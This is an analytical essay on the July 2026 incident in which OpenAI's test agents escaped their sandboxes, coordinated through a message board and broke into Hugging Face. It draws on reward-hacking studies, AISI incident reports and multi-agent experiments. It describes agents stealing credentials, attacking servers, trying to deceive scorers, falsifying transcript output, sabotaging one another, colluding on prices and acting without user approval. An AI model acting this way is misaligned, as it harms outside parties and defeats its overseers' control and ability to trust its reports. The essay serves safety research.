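# Why predictable failures among AI agents can still warrant concern

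## The July 2026 incident and the question it raises

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment, contacted one another and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this; they were trying to pass the test. The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and no other customer content.

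People in the field had also been expecting something like this. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), likens the attack to a scenario "the industry has been forecasting". Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own and called the same events "an unprecedented cyber incident". In late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the incident as a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

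That last reaction needs some explaining. If experts could have foreseen the behaviour, and the damage was limited, why worry?

### Agents, evaluations and scorers

A language model by itself produces text. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, with little human direction. It writes out its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats this cycle until it finishes or reaches its computing limit, which can take days. Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought. The full record of reasoning, actions and results is a transcript, and nearly everything known about why the agents behaved as they did in July comes from transcripts.

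Developers test a model before they release it, partly to decide which safeguards it needs. These tests are called evaluations. In this case, OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks, that outside researchers built to measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each task gives the agent a target program and a particular flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, because it wanted to know the most that its models could do.

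ExploitGym measures an agent's capability, not its propensity, meaning what an agent tends to do when it is able. The July run was very informative about propensity, although nobody had designed it to be. OpenAI built an evaluation only afterwards to measure how readily a model breaks into surrounding infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym.

Developers have thousands of attempts to mark, so they use an automated scorer, a program that passes or fails each submission. The scorer checks only what its designers thought to include, and an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work. Getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. In the standard example, which is about a decade old, an agent learning to play a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. OpenAI reports that most reward hacks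 in current models are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that they have grown more complex as models have improved. In one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found a way to reach the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. The agents had no direct connection to the internet and no tool for contacting each other. OpenAI lets agents delegate work to one another on some other tasks, but it intended each of these to work alone. Because agents often need to install software to do useful work, OpenAI left them access to Artifactory, a store of software packages that it ran internally. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, and all the sandboxes used the same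 one. Agents in separate sandboxes came to notice each other through Artifactory, and they also got out of their sandboxes through it.

### From 7 July to 21 July

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, after a short pause to repair Artifactory, which earlier agent activity had knocked out. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the agents' transcripts to reconstruct much of what followed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, with different budgets. Many had received a task that no agent could complete by the permitted means, and these were usually the agents that looked for another way.

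By the afternoon of 8 July (all times are UTC), a few agents were passing notes to each other through Artifactory. Late that evening another agent, which had not seen those notes, started what became the main message board. It had concluded that the flaw assigned to it could never yield the flag, and it asked for ideas. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. From then on the separate test runs formed a multi-agent system, meaning several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone intended it.

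Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag, so they did not simply submit it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the flag alone would have passed. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer, and that effort led to the Hugging Face break-in.

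On 10 July an agent found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got private files out of a Hugging Face server. By the afternoon agents had combined the credentials with previously unknown security flaws and were running their own commands on the company's machines. Agents dropped other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calculates that the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of Hugging Face servers in under thirteen hours.

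At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven agents that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since so many stopped together, but they do not know what it was. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Activity had already fallen considerably by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

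Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. Its staff had established that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the entire intrusion, but they could not tell which language model it ran on. They reported the matter to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials. Agents had lost access to Hugging Face but kept working inside OpenAI's own research systems, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials on 20 July. It learned that Hugging Face had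 already done so because its attacker had been using them. OpenAI thus discovered its agents' role nine days after they sent their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it made that role public on 21 July.

### How many agents, and which models

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. The rest never used the board, but their absence is little evidence of what they would have done there, given how readily the agents that did find it joined in.

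The 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The raw record has about 1.2 million entries because agents had to cut files into hundreds or thousands of fragments to post them. Wijk and colleagues identified roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages, and estimate that the entries they could not classify contain a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages.

The attacking agents ran on two models. About 95% used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which the investigators call by OpenAI's own label, the "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. OpenAI says that HPIM is similar in scale to its public model of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it trained HPIM for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The remaining 5% or so used GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that customers' versions carry.

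The 95% is a share of the participating agents, and without knowing how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, we cannot calculate the rate at which each model joined. The figure therefore doesn't prove that the trouble lay with one peculiar prototype. The other 5% of the 700 is still about 35 agents running on Sol, a model that was already on sale. But Sol agents were fewer and also contributed less to the attack. By OpenAI's account, HPIM agents worked out the main chain of steps into Hugging Face, while Sol agents mostly reproduced or used what others had found.

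### Who investigated, and under what limits

Hugging Face did its own forensic work and recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. OpenAI investigated with the help of CrowdStrike, a security company. Hugging Face and OpenAI both had a stake in the findings, and outsiders wanted to know how the agents reasoned as well as what route they took. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, includes the question "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

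The independent account comes from three people. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. They were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, six days in all.

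The return visits changed the findings substantially. The team started its first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and by the second visit it had about 285. A check by OpenAI then suggested that those 285 held only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, the company supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a plain text search for the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. This means few participants can be missing, though parts of many transcripts may be. The transcripts are also not fully reliable, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified some of the recorded output, in what look like small trials.

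Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text), far more than three people could read in six days, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents and checked what they could by hand. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so one summary of a plainly deceptive act never made clear that it was deceptive. The team noticed no deliberate lying by the analysis agents, but doubts that it would have caught any.

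These problems affect some findings more than others. The count of 1,200 agents on the board comes from a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The count of 700 attackers depends on Sol having correctly labelled what each agent was doing, which is fairly easy when the activity is breaking into a named company. Motives are harder to label. Hugging Face and OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The independent team concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and its evidence includes a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. The analysis agents tagged 97 of them as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' attempts. The ranking of the two motives is only a reasonable guess, because the two groups overlap so much and the team had no time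 to inspect the labels closely.

OpenAI and the investigators also agreed in advance that the inquiry would cover seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark itself contributed. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the earlier episodes in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry also excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans for repair. It did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern of incidents, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The last two questions bear directly on how much to worry. The investigators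 could not have run tests to answer them at the time either, because OpenAI had locked HPIM away after the incident and had left them no means of running it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used HPIM, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many passages in the report are paraphrases. The investigators state that, apart from the gaps they mark, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they were aware while drafting that their report might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by the substance. Their report and OpenAI's both came out on 26 August. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their task.

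### Surprise, harm and trajectory

Asking why anyone should worry about a foreseeable incident that did limited damage raises three questions. The first is how improbable the events were before they happened, for a given observer and under a given description. The second is how much damage the agents did, and how much the incident could credibly have done had it gone further. The third is how the frequency and potential harm of such incidents are changing.

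## How persistence and an impossible task lead agents to odd behaviour

An impossible task is one that an agent cannot complete by the permitted means, usually because of a mistake in the task's design. Persistence is an agent's tendency to keep trying after repeated failure instead of stopping or reporting that it is stuck. Neither is alarming by itself, since people often set each other impossible tasks by accident, and persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful. Together they account for much of what the agents did in July, including things that look bizarre at first, such as leaving notes for strangers in a store of software packages.

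### From a failed attempt to a barred route

An agent tries the obvious approaches first. On an ExploitGym task, it reads the target's source code, runs the program and tries to use the assigned flaw to take control of the machine. If that fails, it reasons about why and tries something else. One of these ordinary ideas usually works if the task is solvable, but none can work if the task is impossible, so the agent eventually turns to unusual ones, such as finding a different version of the target, looking for a solution someone may have published, or investigating the program that marks the test or the network the agent is running on. Some of these are not allowed. An agent can reach them without having set out to break a rule, although many of the July agents recognised in their reasoning that they were going beyond what was allowed.

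Wijk and colleagues describe this progression. The ExploitGym tasks concern flaws in existing software, so stuck agents often thought of downloading another version of that software or looking up instructions online. Both ideas led them towards Artifactory. One agent reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that its task might be impossible, so it would exploit the surrounding infrastructure as a backup.

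A search like this ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget. An agent can't honestly succeed at an impossible task, and a persistent one is unlikely to give up. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks, and it had given some agents enough budget to run for days.

An agent may keep searching for a solution even after it realises that its task is impossible. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible because its target program throws away the output of the flawed code. A person would probably have told whoever set the task. The agent, which had by then spent seven hours exploring what it could do with Artifactory, instead asked other agents for ideas.

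### What a thousand attempts do to a small probability

The more times an agent tries a barred route, the more likely it is to get through, even if it becomes no more skilled. In an invented example, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 1% for ten attempts, 10% for a hundred, and 63% for a thousand.

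Real attempts are not independent. An agent learns from its failures, which raises the odds, but it may also repeat one mistake in many forms. If a route is securely closed, the chance of success is zero however often the agent tries. The 63% therefore does not estimate anything that happened in July. Still, a barrier that stops nearly every attempt can fail against an agent that keeps trying, and a short test will make that barrier look safer than it is. With these numbers, a tester who watched ten attempts would have only a 1% chance of seeing a success. A hundred agents making ten attempts each would also have a 63% chance of at least one success, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents.

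### Why developers end up with persistent agents

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an agent has been failing at a task for an hour. If it stops and reports the problem, a simple scorer gives it zero. If it carries on, it will nearly always get zero too, but perhaps one run in 200 happens to find something that passes and scores 1. Carrying on then scores 0.005 on average, so training will favour it over stopping. Training will also favour whatever the successful run did, whether or not it was permitted.

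A developer could correct this by rewarding accurate reports that a task is broken, but scoring those reports would require knowing which tasks are broken. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration mistakes and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

In one example, an agent in training had to publish a post with a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had far greater access rights than the task needed. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and it received a positive reward.

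OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind HPIM, the persistent internal model that drove the July attack, and found that this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on. Reinforcement would produce such a rise, but so could growing skill, because a more skilled agent finds more openings. The rise alone therefore doesn't show whether the model became more inclined to probe or only more able to.

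Developers can't simply train persistence away, because they would lose much of what they want from the agent. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) introduced the *ExploitGym* benchmark, they gave agents two hours for each task, then repeated the test with six hours for two of Anthropic's models. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved about 15 tasks, almost all of them in the first half hour. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

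In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 gave up easily, often deciding early that its target was not exploitable. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task and solved seven, while Opus 4.6 spent an average of 67 minutes and solved 15. Opus 4.7 must sometimes have been right to stop, but it failed at least eight tasks that Opus 4.6 solved. After two hours of failure, an agent often can't be sure whether a task needs another hour or is impossible.

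### Three agents with missing files

OpenAI found the same pattern in ordinary training tasks two months before the Hugging Face incident. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using material from several Google Drive links, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned at length about how to get the files, then tried to make Artifactory, one of the few tools it could reach, fetch them from outside. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file in Artifactory.

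On 12 May, in a different training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file and that they could communicate through Artifactory, so it left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

A third agent needed the same file on 13 May. This one had internet access and tried permitted methods first, searching for the file by name, digital fingerprint and protein sequence, and through source code. When these failed, it guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face and searched there, using a Hugging Face user's access token that was already publicly exposed. On the same day, other agents began to find the notes in Artifactory, which developed into a message board.

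None of the three agents had a hacking task. The third case shows the mechanism most clearly because OpenAI's account lists the agent's attempts in order, and the agent used the stolen token last.

### How many ExploitGym tasks were impossible

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures on their benchmark may come from flaws that nobody can exploit, but they don't say how many. The figure people cite comes from *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post whose author emailed the benchmark's creators. The creators estimated that 60 to 70% of the 898 tasks are solvable with the target's standard defences off, which leaves 30 to 40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, impossible. The impossible share would be higher with the defences on.

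OpenAI instead counted the tasks that no model had ever answered correctly across many attempts, and found 198 of 898 (22%). This doesn't fit the creators' estimate, because if models have solved the other 700, at most 198 can be impossible.

The most likely explanation is that the two sides counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the agent had used the assigned flaw, while OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. In Wang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, 90 of them without using the assigned flaw. In a few cases, an agent decided that its assigned flaw was useless and looked for a new one in the same target, a mild version of what happened in July. OpenAI doesn't say how it counted its 700 "correct answers". If they include flags that agents reached without the assigned flaw, then some of those tasks are impossible too,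 and the creators' estimate could be right.

The link between stuck agents and the message board is much clearer. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the distinct tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, but an agent that can't find a working route keeps searching whether or not one exists. Agents on very hard tasks also ran for longer, which gave them more time to come across the board.

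OpenAI also found that agents with a higher reasoning-effort setting, which lets a model think longer, were more likely to take part in the board. OpenAI chose those settings, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to unruly agents happening to run longer.

### Experiments on impossible tasks

The July data can't show how the same agents would have behaved if every task had been solvable. For that we need experiments in which researchers control whether a task is possible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming tasks and altered the unit tests, which are small checks that run a piece of code and compare its output with an expected value. In one version they changed a single expected value so that it contradicted the written specification. In the other they added a second check that required a different answer from the first, so that no program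 could pass both without cheating. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks that involved repairing large, real software projects and had been made impossible by changing one expected value in the tests. On short, self-contained problems altered in the same way, it cheated on 2.9%. How often an agent cheats on an impossible task therefore varies with the type of task. The repair tasks involved many files and the agents had more tools, which gave them more ways to cheat. Some edited the tests. Others left the tests untouched, as instructed, but wrote code that recognised when it was being tested and returned the expected value.

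The experiment also let agents submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. This raised their honest pass rate on the original, solvable repair tasks from 80% to 83%, averaged over all models, and their cheating rate on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. Both effects were small, but the runs were also much shorter than those of agents that work for days.

Two cases from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, are closer in severity to what happened in July. In one, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a hacking evaluation so that no agent could solve it. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The model did no damage and no information leaked.

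AISI's *Incident Report* covers a more serious case, from 25 to 28 July. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer rejected it.

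This second exercise was not impossible, but in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. Agents act on what they believe about a task, so one that only seems impossible can have the same effect as one that is. But AISI also reports that in some runs the agent behaved this way with all the instructions it needed. An impossible task therefore makes such behaviour more likely but is not necessary for it. AISI also lists persistence among the causes. It says that it had not told the agents to refrain from deceiving people or misusing their internet access, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

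### Giving agents a way to report that they are stuck

If agents behave oddly because nothing ends their search, giving them an acceptable way to end it should help. Zhong and colleagues tried two remedies on the tasks with contradictory tests. The first was to change the instructions. The loosest version told the agent to pass all the tests without modifying them, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a test that contradicted the specification. The second was to let an agent that found an error in the task submit a short phrase asking for human intervention, which would end its run immediately.

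| Remedy | Type of task | Model | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Exit | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Exit | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

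On the repair tasks, strictly worded instructions to stop had little effect on their own. The set-up still made the agents complete a fixed number of turns and kept showing them which tests they had failed. Once the agents had an action that ended the run, the two OpenAI models usually took it. This change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which Gomez gave eight models a structured way to report problems, a written policy against reward hacking, or both. Without either measure, agents hacked in 23.6% of cases. With both, reward hacking disappeared in six of the eight models, with no detectable loss in tasks completed. A simple instruction not to hack reduced the rate only to 16.9% and raised costs by about a sixth. When agents reported a defect, they diagnosed it correctly 99.4% of the time, so developers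 would also learn which of their tasks were broken. Among agents given both measures, none that reported a problem also hacked. This may partly reflect self-selection, since the agents most willing to report a problem may also be the least inclined to cheat.

An exit won't help much when an agent cheats for reasons other than being stuck. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning tasks that contained a planted shortcut, such as test data that nearly duplicated the training data. The agents didn't need the shortcut, yet judges classified 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. Prompting the agents to pay attention to whether their results were valid lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

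Hacking was much rarer, at 16.3%, on the task where the data held no pattern to learn and an honest agent could do no better than chance. The judges' rules explain part of this low rate, which seems to count against the idea that hopeless tasks lead agents to cheat. Agents often looked at the answers on this task too, but the judges counted that as hacking only if the final submission used them. The agents could also submit an honest result with a poor score, while an ExploitGym agent without a flag had nothing to submit.

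### Whether the test conditions are to blame

OpenAI calls the July incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. It also stresses that the agents ran without the safeguards in its products. One might conclude that the behaviour is an artefact of the test and that ordinary users have little to worry about.

Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5 and reran ExploitGym. The filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. A customer therefore could not have completed those tasks with the public product.

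But those filters screen for dangerous hacking requests, and a request to fill in a spreadsheet isn't one. The tasks of 8 and 12 May gave no grounds for refusal, though the filters might have caught some of what the agents did later. The cheating in ImpossibleBench didn't depend on removing a hacking filter either. The tasks were ordinary programming, and Zhong and colleagues had worked on their instructions to keep cheating as low as they could. That cheating was trivial compared with a break-in, but it began in the same way, with an agent that could not pass honestly and did not stop.

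Agents can also affect the outside world during a test. Developers run enormous numbers of agents in training and evaluation, often without the safeguards used in the versions they give to customers, and on networks that connect to other people's systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, but the attack affected the company just as it would have outside one.

OpenAI has since used the evaluation it built after the incident to compare its production system prompt and harness with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before any task, and a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it running. In preliminary experiments, the production version could cut the rate of break-ins to surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

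This is strong evidence that a model's propensity is not fixed. The production setup greatly changes how the model uses its hacking skill without reducing the skill itself. The result also suggests that July's agents behaved much worse than the same models would have in OpenAI's products. Stating a rule can't fully explain the difference, because the July agents were also told to use only the assigned flaw. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised it to attack the target server and nothing at Hugging Face.

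OpenAI published the ratio without the rates behind it, so readers can't tell how much of the behaviour remains. If half of all runs under the research setup ended in a break-in, a hundredfold cut would leave one in 200, or about fifty in ten thousand runs. If the starting rate were 1%, about one run in ten thousand would still end in a break-in. In the invented example from earlier, cutting the chance per attempt from 0.1% to 0.001% lowers the risk over a thousand attempts from 63% to 1%, but the risk reaches 63% again over a hundred thousand attempts. OpenAI also says only that the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe its best result and not a typical one.

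The improvement may not carry over to other kinds of task, either. In ImpossibleBench, strict wording cut GPT-5's cheating on short problems by a factor of about ninety, which is close to OpenAI's result. On the software repairs, similar wording reduced the cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. An agent that stays within its limits when it works alone may also exceed them when hundreds of others are offering it methods and asking for its help, as they were in July.

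## What changes when many agents share what they find

"Coordination failure" can refer to two opposite problems in a group of agents. Agents may fail to work together when they should, and so repeat or undo each other's work or leave the job unfinished. They may also work together when they should not, as OpenAI's agents did in July on a test that OpenAI meant each of them to take alone. Most of the evidence below on failed teamwork comes from experiments, while the July message board is the main case of unrequested teamwork.

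### Agents that fail to work together

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven popular frameworks that run several agents as a team, for example by assigning them roles in a small software company. Six human experts reviewed more than 200 transcripts, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. The paper charts failure rates for six of the systems, ranging from 41% to 86.7%.

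Those rates count every task a team did not complete, including tasks a single agent would also have failed. Only about 37% of the failures came from how the agents dealt with each other, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent had said. Another 42% came from how people specified the system or its task, and 21% from poor checking of the results. The teams also ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. But Cemri and colleagues expected that better models would not be enough to prevent the failures, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable.

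Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a partial test of that expectation, in which teams of up to 80 agents had twelve hours to build an online fantasy game. In a team of 80, agents running on the older Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding each other's files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged the results. Better models helped, but assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

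Agents can do much better on a job when they can test the results automatically. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents sharing one codebase wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, and the work cost about $20,000.

Even when agents can talk, what one of them knows may not reach the rest. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong choice, and the facts favouring the right one were scattered among individuals. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

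In one of its experiments, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible jobs. Each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and disguised some of the sabotage. None had been given a harmful instruction, and each would have been harmless alone.

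Anthropic ran this set-up 120 times for each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent locked the others out and then let them back in. In several of those runs, the agents agreed, without any user's approval, to settle the conflict with a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the translation their own user had asked for.

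Anthropic also set up a simulated market where three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. The problem here is too much coordination rather than too little, because a market depends on sellers acting independently.

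### What sharing adds

Communication can greatly increase the number of agents that get past a barrier, even if no agent becomes more skilled. Suppose 1,000 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a way through. If they can't communicate, about ten will find it. If they can, the first to find it posts it, and all 1,000 can get through.

Sharing helps more when a route takes several steps. Suppose a route needs two discoveries, and an agent has a 1% chance of making each. A lone agent makes both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 isolated agents completes the route is about 10%. A group that shares its findings needs only one agent to make each discovery. The chance that at least one of 1,000 agents makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%, so the group will almost certainly have both. If the route needs three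 discoveries, the chance that any isolated agent succeeds drops to about 0.1%, while the group's chance stays above 99.9%.

In the July attack, one agent found the credentials and the way to read private files, a second then reproduced that method and posted it in usable form, and a third was the first to run commands on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues could not test how far one agent would have got alone, but they think it unlikely that even a very long-running agent of similar skill could have reached some of the board's milestones.

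Real agents, however, don't search independently. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the game project at once, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. Agents that run on the same model and face the same situation tend to look in the same places, so a thousand of them cover far less than a thousand independent searches would. If they all overlook a route, none can share it with the others. But similarity also makes sharing easier, because a method that works in one agent's sandbox will probably work in another agent's copy of that sandbox.

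Anthropic directly measured the benefit of sharing on a task similar to the one in July. It asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum where they could discuss and review each other's findings. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Separate agents, each assigned its own piece of code, found 21. But the forum group used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. In the core code that both groups examined, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per unit of computation.

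That result fits the invented example, even though it seems to be evidence against the importance of sharing. When a discovery takes one step, sharing spreads it to more agents but doesn't increase the number of discoveries, which is what Anthropic was counting. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, Anderson also argues that a lone agent can find a flaw contained in one piece of code, whereas a real attack gains more from agents that combine their findings and act before the defenders respond.

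### How the agents organised themselves

The July agents had no way to organise their work, so they invented one over about four days. Each chose a name, usually based on its task, and signed its messages with it. Between 7 and 13 July they posted roughly 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that asked for something. They later developed rules for shared equipment that let one agent "own" a file and others call for a hold or a veto.

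Some of these conventions appeared more than once. On the evening of 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, found the main listing too crowded and set up a mailbox too. The agents it worked with began to use it, and others then set up their own. Wijk and colleagues traced one case in which an agent looked at another's mailbox, noted the advantage and made its own.

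The work also passed from one agent to another. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same impossible task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder posted a file of its notes for the new agent, which then directed projects involving hundreds of agents. While it was active, the new agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Developers limit how long an agent may run, but a project can outlast that limit when agents hand over their notes.

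Agents also took risks for each other. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent working alone could watch it. But an agent about to submit could leave behind a small program that reported what the scorer did to the board, where other agents could read it. The agent would gain nothing from this, and a fault in the program might make the agent fail. After many unsuccessful attempts, one of these experiments revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

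The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mostly among agents whose budgets were nearly used up. Some recruiters pressed hard. One told a hesitant agent that its own score was already worthless, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. Others urged another agent, which still had a very large budget, to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

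Agents that had seen the flag for their task thought the scorer would disqualify them for it, so many volunteers believed they had little to lose. Agents with more to lose were sometimes less willing to volunteer. The agent that first proposed the experiments on the scorer prepared one of its own, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its result was too high.

### Why so many joined the attack

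About 20% of the board's established members were taking part in the attack before an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. The share then climbed steeply to more than 90%.

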